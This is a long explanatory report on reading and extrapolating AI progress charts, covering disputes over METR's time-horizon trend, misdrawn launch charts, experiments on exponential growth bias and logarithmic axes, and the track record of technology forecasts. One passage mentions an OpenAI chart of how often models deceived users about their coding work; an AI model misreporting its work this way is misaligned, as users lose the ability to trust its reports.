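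Forecasts depend heavily on whether progress jumped once or its slope became steeper. METR's line rises about 29 points a year after the break, which implies about 15 a year before it. A single jump of 14 points, followed by the old pace, would give the same 29 points in the first year. In the second year, the steeper slope would add another 29 points, while the old pace would add 15. dprkay thinks METR ruled out a jump alone, but that a jump plus a more modest acceleration fits quite well. On this view, progress in much of 2026 was about 1.5 times the old pace and has only recently approached twice that pace. dprkay also allows that the pattern may be noise.

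The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, has a simpler explanation. The index accelerated in 2024 because OpenAI did, having introduced reasoning models and pulled ahead of everyone else. Anthropic's scores show no such break in 2024, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. Each company may therefore have sped up once, by roughly a factor of two, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. In this account, the frontier is not moving at four times its original pace, as it would be after two successive general accelerations. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 break, because they were not good enough then, so nostalgebraist asks why they should get the credit for Anthropic's.

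Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. The table below compares the first and last models in each period and ignores those in between.

| Company | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 13 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 21 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 11 |
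| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22 |

Anthropic's rows fit nostalgebraist's account well, since its pace was steady until autumn 2025 and faster afterwards. OpenAI's last row does not fit, because OpenAI appears to have sped up again at the same time, as one would expect if AI were now helping everybody. Neither company had beaten its record by late July 2026, however, and extending the last periods to that date lowers OpenAI's pace to 14, hardly different from the year before, and Anthropic's to 19. Whether both companies sped up in late 2025 or only Anthropic did depends on whether the last three months are counted.

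Industry totals can mislead in a similar way when one company overtakes another. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this for revenue. Anthropic is growing faster than OpenAI, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. Suppose one company earns 90 and triples every year, and another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Together they grow 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, though neither company's growth has sped up. The industry's acceleration is real, but it can't continue once the faster company makes up nearly all of the total.

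METR faced the same kind of objection to its chart of OpenAI's pretraining loss, which drew two straight lines that meet in February 2026. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 in those terms. If gw is right, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and its slope is a poor guide to 2027. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks METR should have listed it as the default explanation.

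### Titles and bars

A chart's title can decide its message, because many people will see only the chart. When METR published its 2025 trial of AI coding tools, it expected viewers to share the graph without reading further. It considered emphasising "Developers Overestimate Speedup" instead of "AI Slows Down Developers" (METR, 2025). Both descriptions are true of the data, but the evidence for the overestimate was stronger, because the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero. Sceptics went on to quote the slowdown.

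A chart can also be drawn wrongly. On 7 August 2025, in the livestream that launched GPT-5, OpenAI showed a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to public software. GPT-5 scored 74.9% with reasoning and 52.8% without it, o3 scored 69.1%, and GPT-4o scored 30.8%. The printed scores were correct, but o3's bar was the same height as GPT-4o's and shorter than the part of GPT-5's bar that stood for 52.8%. The bars made GPT-5's lead over o3 look much larger than it was, which was less than six points.

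Another chart in the same presentation had the opposite fault. It compared how often models deceived users about coding work, and it labelled GPT-5 at 50.0% and o3 at 47.4%, but GPT-5's bar was much shorter. OpenAI's written announcement gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%, so the bar was about right and the label was wrong. Altman called the episode a "mega chart screwup", and OpenAI's website had the correct versions. Since one of the two errors made GPT-5 look worse than it was, carelessness is a more likely explanation than a plan to deceive. Viewers caught both errors within hours because the numbers were printed next to the bars.

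## Do readers understand exponential charts, and do charts change minds?

Experiments since the 1970s have found that people often misread charts of exponential growth, even when the charts are accurate. This mistake is harder to notice than a badly drawn bar, which readers can catch by checking the number printed beside it. Most of these experiments used invented numbers or COVID-19 cases, so they are only indirect evidence about AI charts.

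### How much growth people miss

In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the results with a formula. If each step really multiplies the series by e^b, people continue it as if each step multiplied it by

α × e^(βb)

Here α is usually 1 or a little more, and β is the share of the growth exponent that people take into account. Someone who extrapolates perfectly has a β of 1. Most people had a β of about 0.20 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph.

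For example, an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975 will reach 22,026 in 1980 if the trend holds. With α at 1, a typical person would guess about 400 from the numbers and about 180 from a graph. These are first impressions, because the experimenters asked for intuition rather than calculation.

To someone who perceives only a fifth of the exponent (a β of 0.20), a doubling time seems five times as long as it is. Suppose the best AI model has a time horizon of 12 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. It will reach 96 hours in a year, but this person would expect about 18.

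Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, use the term "exponential growth bias" for the tendency to treat exponential functions as straight lines. At 7% interest, $1,000 grows to about $7,600 in thirty years, but someone who adds the first year's interest every year would expect $3,100. They found that households with more of the bias borrow more and save less, even after controlling for many other differences.

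A longer history of the trend doesn't help people extend it, as Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978). People do better with falling series. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave students series that fall exponentially, the median β rose from about 0.20 to between 0.54 and 0.65. Altman's claim that the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year describes a series of this kind, so people may extend it more accurately than a rising curve.

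A second group of students estimated when a falling series would reach a given level, and they did better still. About three quarters of their answers were no more than two years late on a five-year forecast. People arguing about AI also tend to want a date, but Timmers and Wagenaar asked for dates only with falling series.

Wording also affects understanding. Schonger and Sele described the same epidemic to more than 400 people in different ways. With two common wordings, most people drastically underestimated how many cases protective measures would prevent. Giving the doubling time instead of the growth rate reduced the error, which supports METR's habit of quoting doubling times. But according to Medical Xpress' *Grasping exponential growth* (2020), earlier experiments had found that warning people about the bias does little to correct it.

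One COVID-19 study found that a warning did work. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies in the United States in March 2020. In the first, people guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They guessed too high for the early days and too low for the last two, but had the overall size of the outbreak roughly right. In the second, three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days made the guesses more accurate. In the third, everyone knew the doubling time and forecast cases 15 days ahead. People who first worked through four intermediate dates gave final estimates 173% higher than people who estimated only the final date.

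Lammers and colleagues suspect that the warning worked because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. If so, a similar warning may work less well for AI, which fewer people see as an immediate danger to themselves.

### What a logarithmic axis fixes, and what it breaks

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and people extend straight lines well. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that their linear extrapolations were precise and largely unbiased.

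In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. When cases grew by an average of 31% a day, people who saw a logarithmic axis were close to the right answer, and at 34% they were still closer than people who saw a linear axis. At faster rates the logarithmic axis lost most of its advantage. People underestimated most when a linear axis ran up to 10,000 cases, as it would if the chart also showed a more advanced epidemic, because the early growth then looked almost flat. Early growth also looks almost flat on a linear chart of AI time horizons when the axis extends far enough to include the newest model.

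But readers also have to get values off the chart, and they do this badly with a logarithmic axis. *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis et al., 2020) showed 2,074 US residents the country's COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. It asked them in which of two successive periods of about a week deaths had risen more, then asked a similar question about an imaginary infection. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas et al., 2023) gave students in Vilnius a chart of imaginary cases in three countries, with one axis or the other, and tested how well they could read it and forecast from it.

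| Study | Question | Correct, linear axis | Correct, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romano and colleagues | When did COVID-19 deaths rise more? | 84% | 41% |
| Romano and colleagues | The same for an imaginary infection | 92% | 10% |
| Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | How many cases were there on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | When did cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | Which country's path will a third country follow? | 60% | 96% |

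A score of 10% is much worse than guessing. Most people in that group misread the axis as linear, so a flattening curve looked to them like a smaller rise in numbers. Romano and colleagues found that both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

The most common mistake among the Vilnius students was reading a point midway between 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic scale as 500 instead of about 300. Someone making this mistake on a chart of time horizons would read a point midway between 1 hour and 100 hours as 50 hours instead of 10. Mathematical training didn't prevent the mistake, and 62% of the computer science students made it, compared with 31% of the foreign language students, although with so few students the difference could be due to chance. The computer science students were also more confident.

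The last row of the table explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies, some of which tested reading and others forecasting. A linear axis is better for reading what has happened, and a logarithmic axis is better for seeing where a trend is heading. The two axes also produce opposite errors in numerical forecasts. The Vilnius students forecast too few cases from the linear chart and too many from the logarithmic one.

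Two slides explaining the axis helped mainly the students with more mathematics. On the day-6 question, the share of correct answers rose from 35% to 89% among computer science students and from 50% to 58% among language students. Every student saw the slides and then answered the same questions about the same data, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing them a second time.

Romano and colleagues summarised their study in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*. A reader objected that their questions favoured the linear chart because all of them were about changes over a week or so. The reader suggested that people might do better with a logarithmic chart when judging whether growth had slowed or forecasting four weeks ahead. The researchers replied that they couldn't rule this out. The Vilnius results suggest that the objection was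 sound, which matters here because people looking at AI charts most often ask whether growth has sped up or slowed.

### When the flat guess is right

In nearly all of these experiments, a guess counts as wrong if it falls below the exponential. That is fair for imaginary data, where the experimenter decides what happens next, but real growth can slow down.

Romano and colleagues asked both groups to forecast actual deaths one week ahead. The average forecast was 63,429 in the linear group and 71,250 in the logarithmic group, both above the true figure of 54,256. The epidemic was slowing in April 2020, and neither group allowed for this enough. Only 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group gave a forecast within the range that was likely under a standard statistical model.

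Experts can misjudge growth too. In the weeks before Germany's first lockdown, experts and politicians warned of exponential growth that the public could not grasp. *COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge* shows that a straight line accounted for 96% of the variation in the daily number of new illnesses in that period, while an exponential accounted for 42%. Someone who had extended the recent trend in a straight line would have come closer than someone who had learned to expect exponential growth.

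For *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, MacRae (2018) asked 250 British managers with some experience to forecast how older technologies would lose ground to newer ones, a process that usually follows an S-curve. Their forecasts also tended to be linear. They were more accurate with tables than with graphs, and their forecasts from tables beat every standard growth model that MacRae tested. Over short periods, a straight line through the last three points matched or beat all the other methods. So forecasting a straight line when the trend is curved is often harmless for next year's value, but leads to much larger errors over many doublings.

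We therefore can't use exponential growth bias to judge whether a cautious forecast of AI is wrong. Someone who expects an 18-hour horizon next year may be underestimating exponential growth, or may have a reason to think it will end.

### Does the chart change what people want done?

Correcting the error about growth seems to change some opinions. In Lammers and colleagues' second and third studies, people who had received help with exponential growth supported social distancing more than those who hadn't. The p-values, 0.019 and 0.024, are moderate evidence, but the article doesn't report the size of the differences. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, a German study, also reports that reducing the bias raised approval of distancing rules.

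The evidence that a chart's scale changes opinions is weaker than its publicity suggests. Romano and colleagues concluded that just changing the scale can alter worry and policy preferences. But they assigned people at random to a linear or a logarithmic chart, so the fairest test is a direct comparison of the two groups, which shows almost no difference. The linear group was slightly more worried about the health crisis (p = 0.08). The groups did not differ detectably in their views on closing businesses, when to reopen them, wearing masks or paying a tax for masks (p-values from 0.46 to 0.97).

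The differences became significant only after the researchers adjusted for other variables, including how well people had answered the questions about the chart. The chart had strongly affected those answers, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create a difference between groups that didn't exist. These results are therefore poor evidence of an effect on policy views. Oddly, the linear group came out more worried but less keen on closing businesses, which the researchers said they had not predicted.

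*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) reports a Canadian experiment that divided 2,500 people into groups that saw a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. Support for staying at home and expectations about when work would resume were practically the same in all three groups. By then, 54% already gave the policy the highest possible rating. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people had either made up their minds or seen so many charts that they learned nothing from one more.

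*The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization* (Pandey and colleagues, 2014), the best-known comparison of charts with tables, gave people the same evidence on subjects such as corporate tax and prison, either as charts or as tables. Charts seemed to persuade better when people had no strong view already, and tables seemed to do better with people who strongly disagreed. This pattern depends on comparing subgroups, so it is suggestive but not established.

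Tal and Wansink (2016) claim in *Blinded with Science* that a graph persuades merely by looking scientific. About 60 people read a description of a new cold medicine, and some also saw a simple graph that added no information. Of those who saw the graph, 97% believed the medicine would reduce illness, compared with 68% of the rest.

*Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2018) reports four repeats of the experiment, with 623 people in all. The text with the graph was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. The graph seemed to help people understand how well the medicine worked, but only slightly. These results are the better guide because they come from ten times as many participants as the first experiment. The worry that AI charts convince audiences by looking scientific has little experimental support.

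### What carries over to AI

Few experiments have tested AI forecasts, and fewer still have tested AI progress charts. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) compared American adults who were each told that transformative AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060 with others who read no forecast. The forecasts made people slightly more anxious about losing work to automation, but hardly changed when they expected job losses or how much they supported policies such as retraining and a basic income. The participants saw no charts, so the experiment can't show what effect a chart would have had, but it suggests that an alarming date changes policy views less than campaigners hope.

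People who say that the public is slow to notice AI progress can cite fifty years of experiments in which people underestimated exponential growth. This bias is strongest for rising numbers and for curves on a linear axis. METR's chart usually has a logarithmic axis, and the Vilnius students guessed too high on that kind of axis. So the same person could underrate AI progress when reading about it in the news and overrate it after seeing the chart.

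In a study by Romano and colleagues, most people shown a simple chart of deaths on a logarithmic axis misread it. That is a good reason to print values on an AI chart and explain its axis. It is not evidence that AI charts exaggerate, because readers who mistake a logarithmic axis for a linear one read individual values as too high and recent increases as too small.

Neither side can use the epidemic studies to link AI charts to policy. A COVID-19 chart plots deaths, which is what people care about. METR's chart plots the length of software tasks, and a reader could extend that line perfectly and still be wrong about jobs. None of these experiments tested whether people notice the assumption that links what a chart measures to the outcome they care about.

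A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the same time-horizon data as a logarithmic chart, a linear chart, a table or a sentence about the doubling time. They would first ask participants about their worry and policy views, then ask them to forecast next year's longest horizon, and finally ask what a 12-hour horizon implies about an AI's ability to complete a 12-hour job. A year later, they could compare the forecasts with the actual longest horizon.

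## How often have extrapolated technology trends come true?

Published success rates for long-range technology forecasts run from 14% to more than 76%. Much of that spread comes from who judged the forecasts, how large a miss they allowed, and whether they compared the result with guessing. Forecasts of a measured quantity, such as the price of a transistor or a solar panel, have a better documented record. They often miss by a large factor, but researchers can now estimate in advance how large the miss is likely to be.

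### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. About 45 of the 100 met that standard.

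The experts gave their highest ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the spread of computers through business, and their lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright thinks this is because computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. His explanation favors extrapolation, but it came after the scores, and 100 forecasts spread over nine fields leave only about 11 in each.

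It is also hard to tell whether 45% is good. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same innovations, so there is no baseline. The score can still be compared with Kahn and Wiener's own confidence. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the list. If they meant that 90 to 95 innovations would arrive, they expected twice as many as actually did. The wording allows a milder reading, but Muehlhauser thinks they were hugely overconfident. They gave odds of up to five to one on a second list of "less likely" innovations, so they must have been even more confident in the first.

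### When three quarters come true

Military forecasts seem to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts made in the 1990s about the year 2020, from five sources that included a think-tank report, a US Army project and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) put the accuracy of such forecasts at 76% or better, depending on the definition of accuracy.

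Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if, by 2020, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use in any technologically developed country. This definition was generous, and judges could also give partial credit. Other choices made the test harder. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats and treated "possible, if research goes well" as a plain prediction. They ignored adoption because armies often buy new weapons only when they need them, and they wanted to test forecasts of technology rather than politics. That is sensible, but it means the 76% describes what somebody managed to build, which is very different from what armies use. They also set no baseline, so nobody knows how many of the 81 forecasts any well-informed officer would have got right.

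Who scores the predictions can matter even more than the definition. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects exponential progress in nearly every field, is often credited with 86% accuracy, because an admirer counted 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct. A stricter scorer gave the same list 7%. That scorer also rated other well-known futurists, and none with enough specific predictions did better than about 10%. The economist Bryan Caplan had a perfect record, but mostly from taking the other side of bold predictions, so a high success rate may only mean that a forecaster took few risks.

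### Forecasts against a random guess

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) provides a baseline, finding that 152 of the 435 forecasts it checked, or 35%, succeeded. Analysts at the company Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more from documents chosen by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The forecasts covered technology, population, the economy, energy and the environment. The analysts could check 435 of them, mostly against at least two published sources. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

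Extrapolation did best among the methods with a reasonable number of forecasts. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for computer models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert opinion. The gap between trends and experts is too large to be chance, but the lead of trends over computer models could easily be chance. The 80 trend forecasts came from only three documents, with success rates of 68% for a NASA study of space, 43% for a United Nations study of city populations and 20% for one on agriculture. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so comparing the methods also partly means comparing different subjects.

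Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. Expert opinion did worse than that, yet the study concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess. It reached this conclusion by testing only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing. A method could pass this test if it was no better than guessing, or if it had too few forecasts to detect a difference.

Mullins found about the same success rate at every horizon and concluded that none was more accurate than another. But the margin for error grew with the horizon, so a guess was more likely to succeed at longer horizons. A 30-year forecast counted as a success if it was off by no more than nine years in either direction.

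| Horizon | Forecasts that succeeded | Random guess under the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 33% | 13% to 22% |
| More than 20 years | 36% | 23% to 38% |

Ten-year forecasts were nearly three times as likely to succeed as a guess. The longest forecasts were hardly better than guesses.

An earlier study by the same company (Fye and colleagues, 2013) covered only technology forecasts and used the same 30% margin. About 38% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range ones. Quantitative methods were again the most accurate, but expert opinion produced the largest number of forecast events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. People who read a date off an AI chart usually also assume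 that the event will happen, and the trend is weaker evidence for that than for the date.

Few researchers who extrapolate technology trends check how their forecasts turned out. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched for articles published from 1990 to 2022 that extrapolated such trends. They found 5,498 candidates and kept 25. One condition was that the researchers had tested their method on data they had not used to fit it, so they were judging their own methods. Most of the comparisons were between kinds of curve, which shows which curve did best but not whether any was good enough to act on. In one study, all the models gave acceptable forecasts but none was best on every data set. In another, on fuel cells, a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S-curve) beat the logistic. These results give no reason to prefer one shape in general.

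### Forecasts of measured costs

Researchers can grade price forecasts without a panel of experts by backtesting them on any long series of prices. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used backtests to compare six formulas for how costs fall, with 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies.

The two best-known formulas are Moore's law and Wright's law. In its general form, Moore's law holds that cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a constant percentage every time total production to date doubles, perhaps because makers learn from experience. Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially too. A formula that combined them fitted the known data well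 but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) again found Wright's law only slightly ahead, and found that the two laws' forecasts usually err in the same direction.

Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the choice of curve can move an AI forecast by years, but none of the six formulas allows for a plateau, and neither did Epoch AI's eight curves. The choice of formula may also matter more for new technologies. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, shows that equally defensible formulas can give very different costs even when they assume the same rate of learning.

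Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a likely range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030.

Trend forecasts have also done better than expert forecasts, at least for energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) compared the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts made up to ten years earlier, some based on Moore's or Wright's law and others on interviews with experts. The formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Still, both methods overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think government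 policies and market changes pushed costs down faster than past data implied.

*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns against concluding that formulas always beat experts. Six technologies is a small sample, and their costs tend to move together, so one surprise in energy policy could have made several forecasts wrong at once.

### How quickly the error grows

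In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be at each horizon. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the cost by 10% this year, next year's changes start from the higher level.

A forecaster estimates the average change from the last m yearly changes and extends it h years ahead. The forecast then goes wrong for two reasons. First, h new shocks arrive. If each has variance K², together they have variance h × K². Second, the estimated average is itself slightly wrong. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and extending it for h years multiplies the error by h and the variance by h². Adding the two gives

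error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

The typical error is the square root of this variance. Here m is the number of yearly changes, so six years of data give an m of 5. A one-year forecast then has a variance of (1 + 1/5)K² = 1.2K², and a five-year forecast has a variance of (5 + 25/5)K² = 10K². The square root of their ratio is 2.9, so the five-year forecast has nearly three times the typical error of the one-year forecast. When there are few data points, the forecaster also has to estimate K from them, which makes every error larger but leaves this ratio unchanged.

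The table gives the typical error as a multiple of K, the size of an ordinary yearly shock.

| Forecast horizon | 6 years of data | 17 years of data | 34 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 20 years | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Extra data barely improve next year's forecast but nearly halve the error at 20 years. When the forecast horizon h equals the length of the data record m, uncertainty about the slope and new shocks contribute equally to the error. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the slope contributes more, and the error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

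Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts, each using six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the simple formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large. This seems to be because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. They corrected for this by adding one number to the formula, chosen to match the errors. In the corrected formula, the five-year error is about 3.7 times the one-year error, so "nearly three times" understates how much errors grow.

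The corrected formula lets a forecaster give probabilities. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year for 33 years, with a typical shock of about 15%, and from this Farmer and Lafond calculated a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They could trust that estimate because they had checked the method on many other technologies.

Fast trends were noisier than slow ones. The cost of polystyrene fell by about 6% a year. Using six years of data, the simple formula would forecast that the cost would fall over the next five years by a factor of 1.35, give or take a factor of 1.33. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half every year, and the same method would forecast a 67-fold fall, give or take a factor of 14. The DNA forecast is fairly reliable about the direction of the cost but not about when sequencing will reach a given price.

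DNA sequencing improved faster than any other technology in the cost data, but METR's time horizon has grown faster still, even at its original seven-month doubling time. The cost data also include no measure of what a machine can do.

### The technologies that drop out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, crude oil, petrol and maize. They reasonably limited the study to technologies that improve, but they selected them using each whole series, including the years they then forecast. Someone choosing a promising technology in its sixth year doesn't know whether it will end up like the transistor or like nuclear power. The published errors are therefore probably smaller than the errors that person should expect.

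They report that their results hardly changed when they randomly left out half of the technologies. This shows that the results don't depend on a few technologies, but it can't reveal the bias, because every technology in the test had already passed the filter.

An earlier, unintentional filter also affected which technologies were studied. Both research teams used whatever data they could find, and Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of prices with no gaps, which rarely exist for products that failed within a few years. Of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond kept, 39 are in their chemicals category, which includes plastics and metals. Many of those series stop in the early 1970s because they come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. They end just before the 1973 oil shock, which made the raw material for many of these products far more expensive.

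Because of selection, we would expect real trends to disappoint more often than the tests suggest. The tests themselves show some sign of this. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs fell somewhat more slowly than Farmer and Lafond's method had forecast, but few series are long enough to test such horizons, so the evidence is thin. The energy forecasts that Meng and colleagues studied were too pessimistic, and *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections for solar power and batteries still are. Mullins found that long-range forecasts were about equally likely to be early or late. So the record doesn't support a general rule that trend forecasts are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

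A new technology has no long data series to extrapolate, so one option is to use the record of similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it has to be customised, and researchers then look up how quickly the costs of comparable technologies have fallen. The experts aren't asked to guess future costs, because they do that badly. In a check on three energy technologies, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. The method works because engineers know what makes a power plant hard to build. It would be harder to apply to AI, because there is no agreed list of comparable technologies.

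### A price, an invention and what people do with it

Mullins gives the example of a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010, which came true because somebody had built one. A forecast that they would be commonplace by then failed, and only this second forecast would have mattered to a road planner.

Predicting which inventions will matter is harder than extrapolating a price trend. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT Technology Review's predictions of breakthrough technologies were poor. It suggests that forecasters would do better to watch components that improve steadily for decades, such as microprocessors and memory chips, because these improvements make new products affordable. This fits Albright's result for computing, but it is still only a suggestion, since cheaper chips make many products possible and most of them never become important.

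Farmer and Lafond's article extrapolated both the price of solar modules and the growth of solar energy. They gave a range and a probability for the price. For growth, they noted that solar could reach 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027 if the trend continued, while an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. A year before 2027, solar power supplies far less than a fifth of the world's energy consumption, although its price has fallen faster than many forecasters expected. Buyers also have to pay for installation and storage, and countries can't replace power stations as quickly as factories can cut prices. Farmer and Lafond had tested their method on thousands of price forecasts, but they wrote that they had not yet developed a method for forecasting production.

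## What happened when technology trends were used to win an argument?

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published *The Emerging Digital Economy*, in which Margherio, Henry and colleagues wrote that computing power had doubled every 18 months for 30 years and that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. They expected personal computers to handle 100,000 million instructions a second by 2012, and the fastest desktop processors of 2011 and 2012 did reach about that speed on a common benchmark. The traffic claim was already out of date when it was published, and investors lost large sums by believing it.

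### The internet that doubled every 100 days

The claim had been true in 1995 and 1996, when internet traffic grew about a hundredfold, or one doubling every 110 days. Before that, traffic had doubled about once a year on the main American internet backbone, which the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, funded and measured until the end of 1994. It had reached 16 terabytes a month by then. In 1997 traffic went back to doubling about once a year, but few people could see the slowdown because private companies now ran the backbone and did not share their figures. According to CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, the true growth rate took five years to emerge, through sales of hardware and bandwidth.

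Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, pieced together estimates from public evidence. The middle column of the table comes from his *Internet growth myths*. The last column extends the 1996 figure at one doubling every 100 days.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
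| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 37 million |

By the end of 2000, the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months overstated traffic by a factor of at least a thousand, and public information was enough to show that something was wrong. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months since 1994, each of 500 million internet users would be receiving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most users had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

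Odlyzko's figures after 1994 are rough, and he worked for a rival of the companies that claimed traffic was doubling every 100 days. But the Swiss academic network gave him exact data for its link to the United States, and traffic on it grew 88% a year for almost five years. The consulting firm RHK, which was more optimistic than Odlyzko, put overall growth at about 200% a year, while doubling every 100 days would be more than 1,100% a year.

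The Commerce Department named UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies, as a source for the figure. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, traced it to a paper from the software company Inktomi that credited UUNET's Mike O'Dell. Odlyzko found that nearly all of UUNET's claims of this kind from 1998 to 2000 were about the capacity of its network, not the traffic on it, but people who repeated the figure mostly dropped the distinction. Within six months of the department's report, Coffman and Odlyzko explained in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* that the figure came from a brief anomaly, but their correction made little difference.

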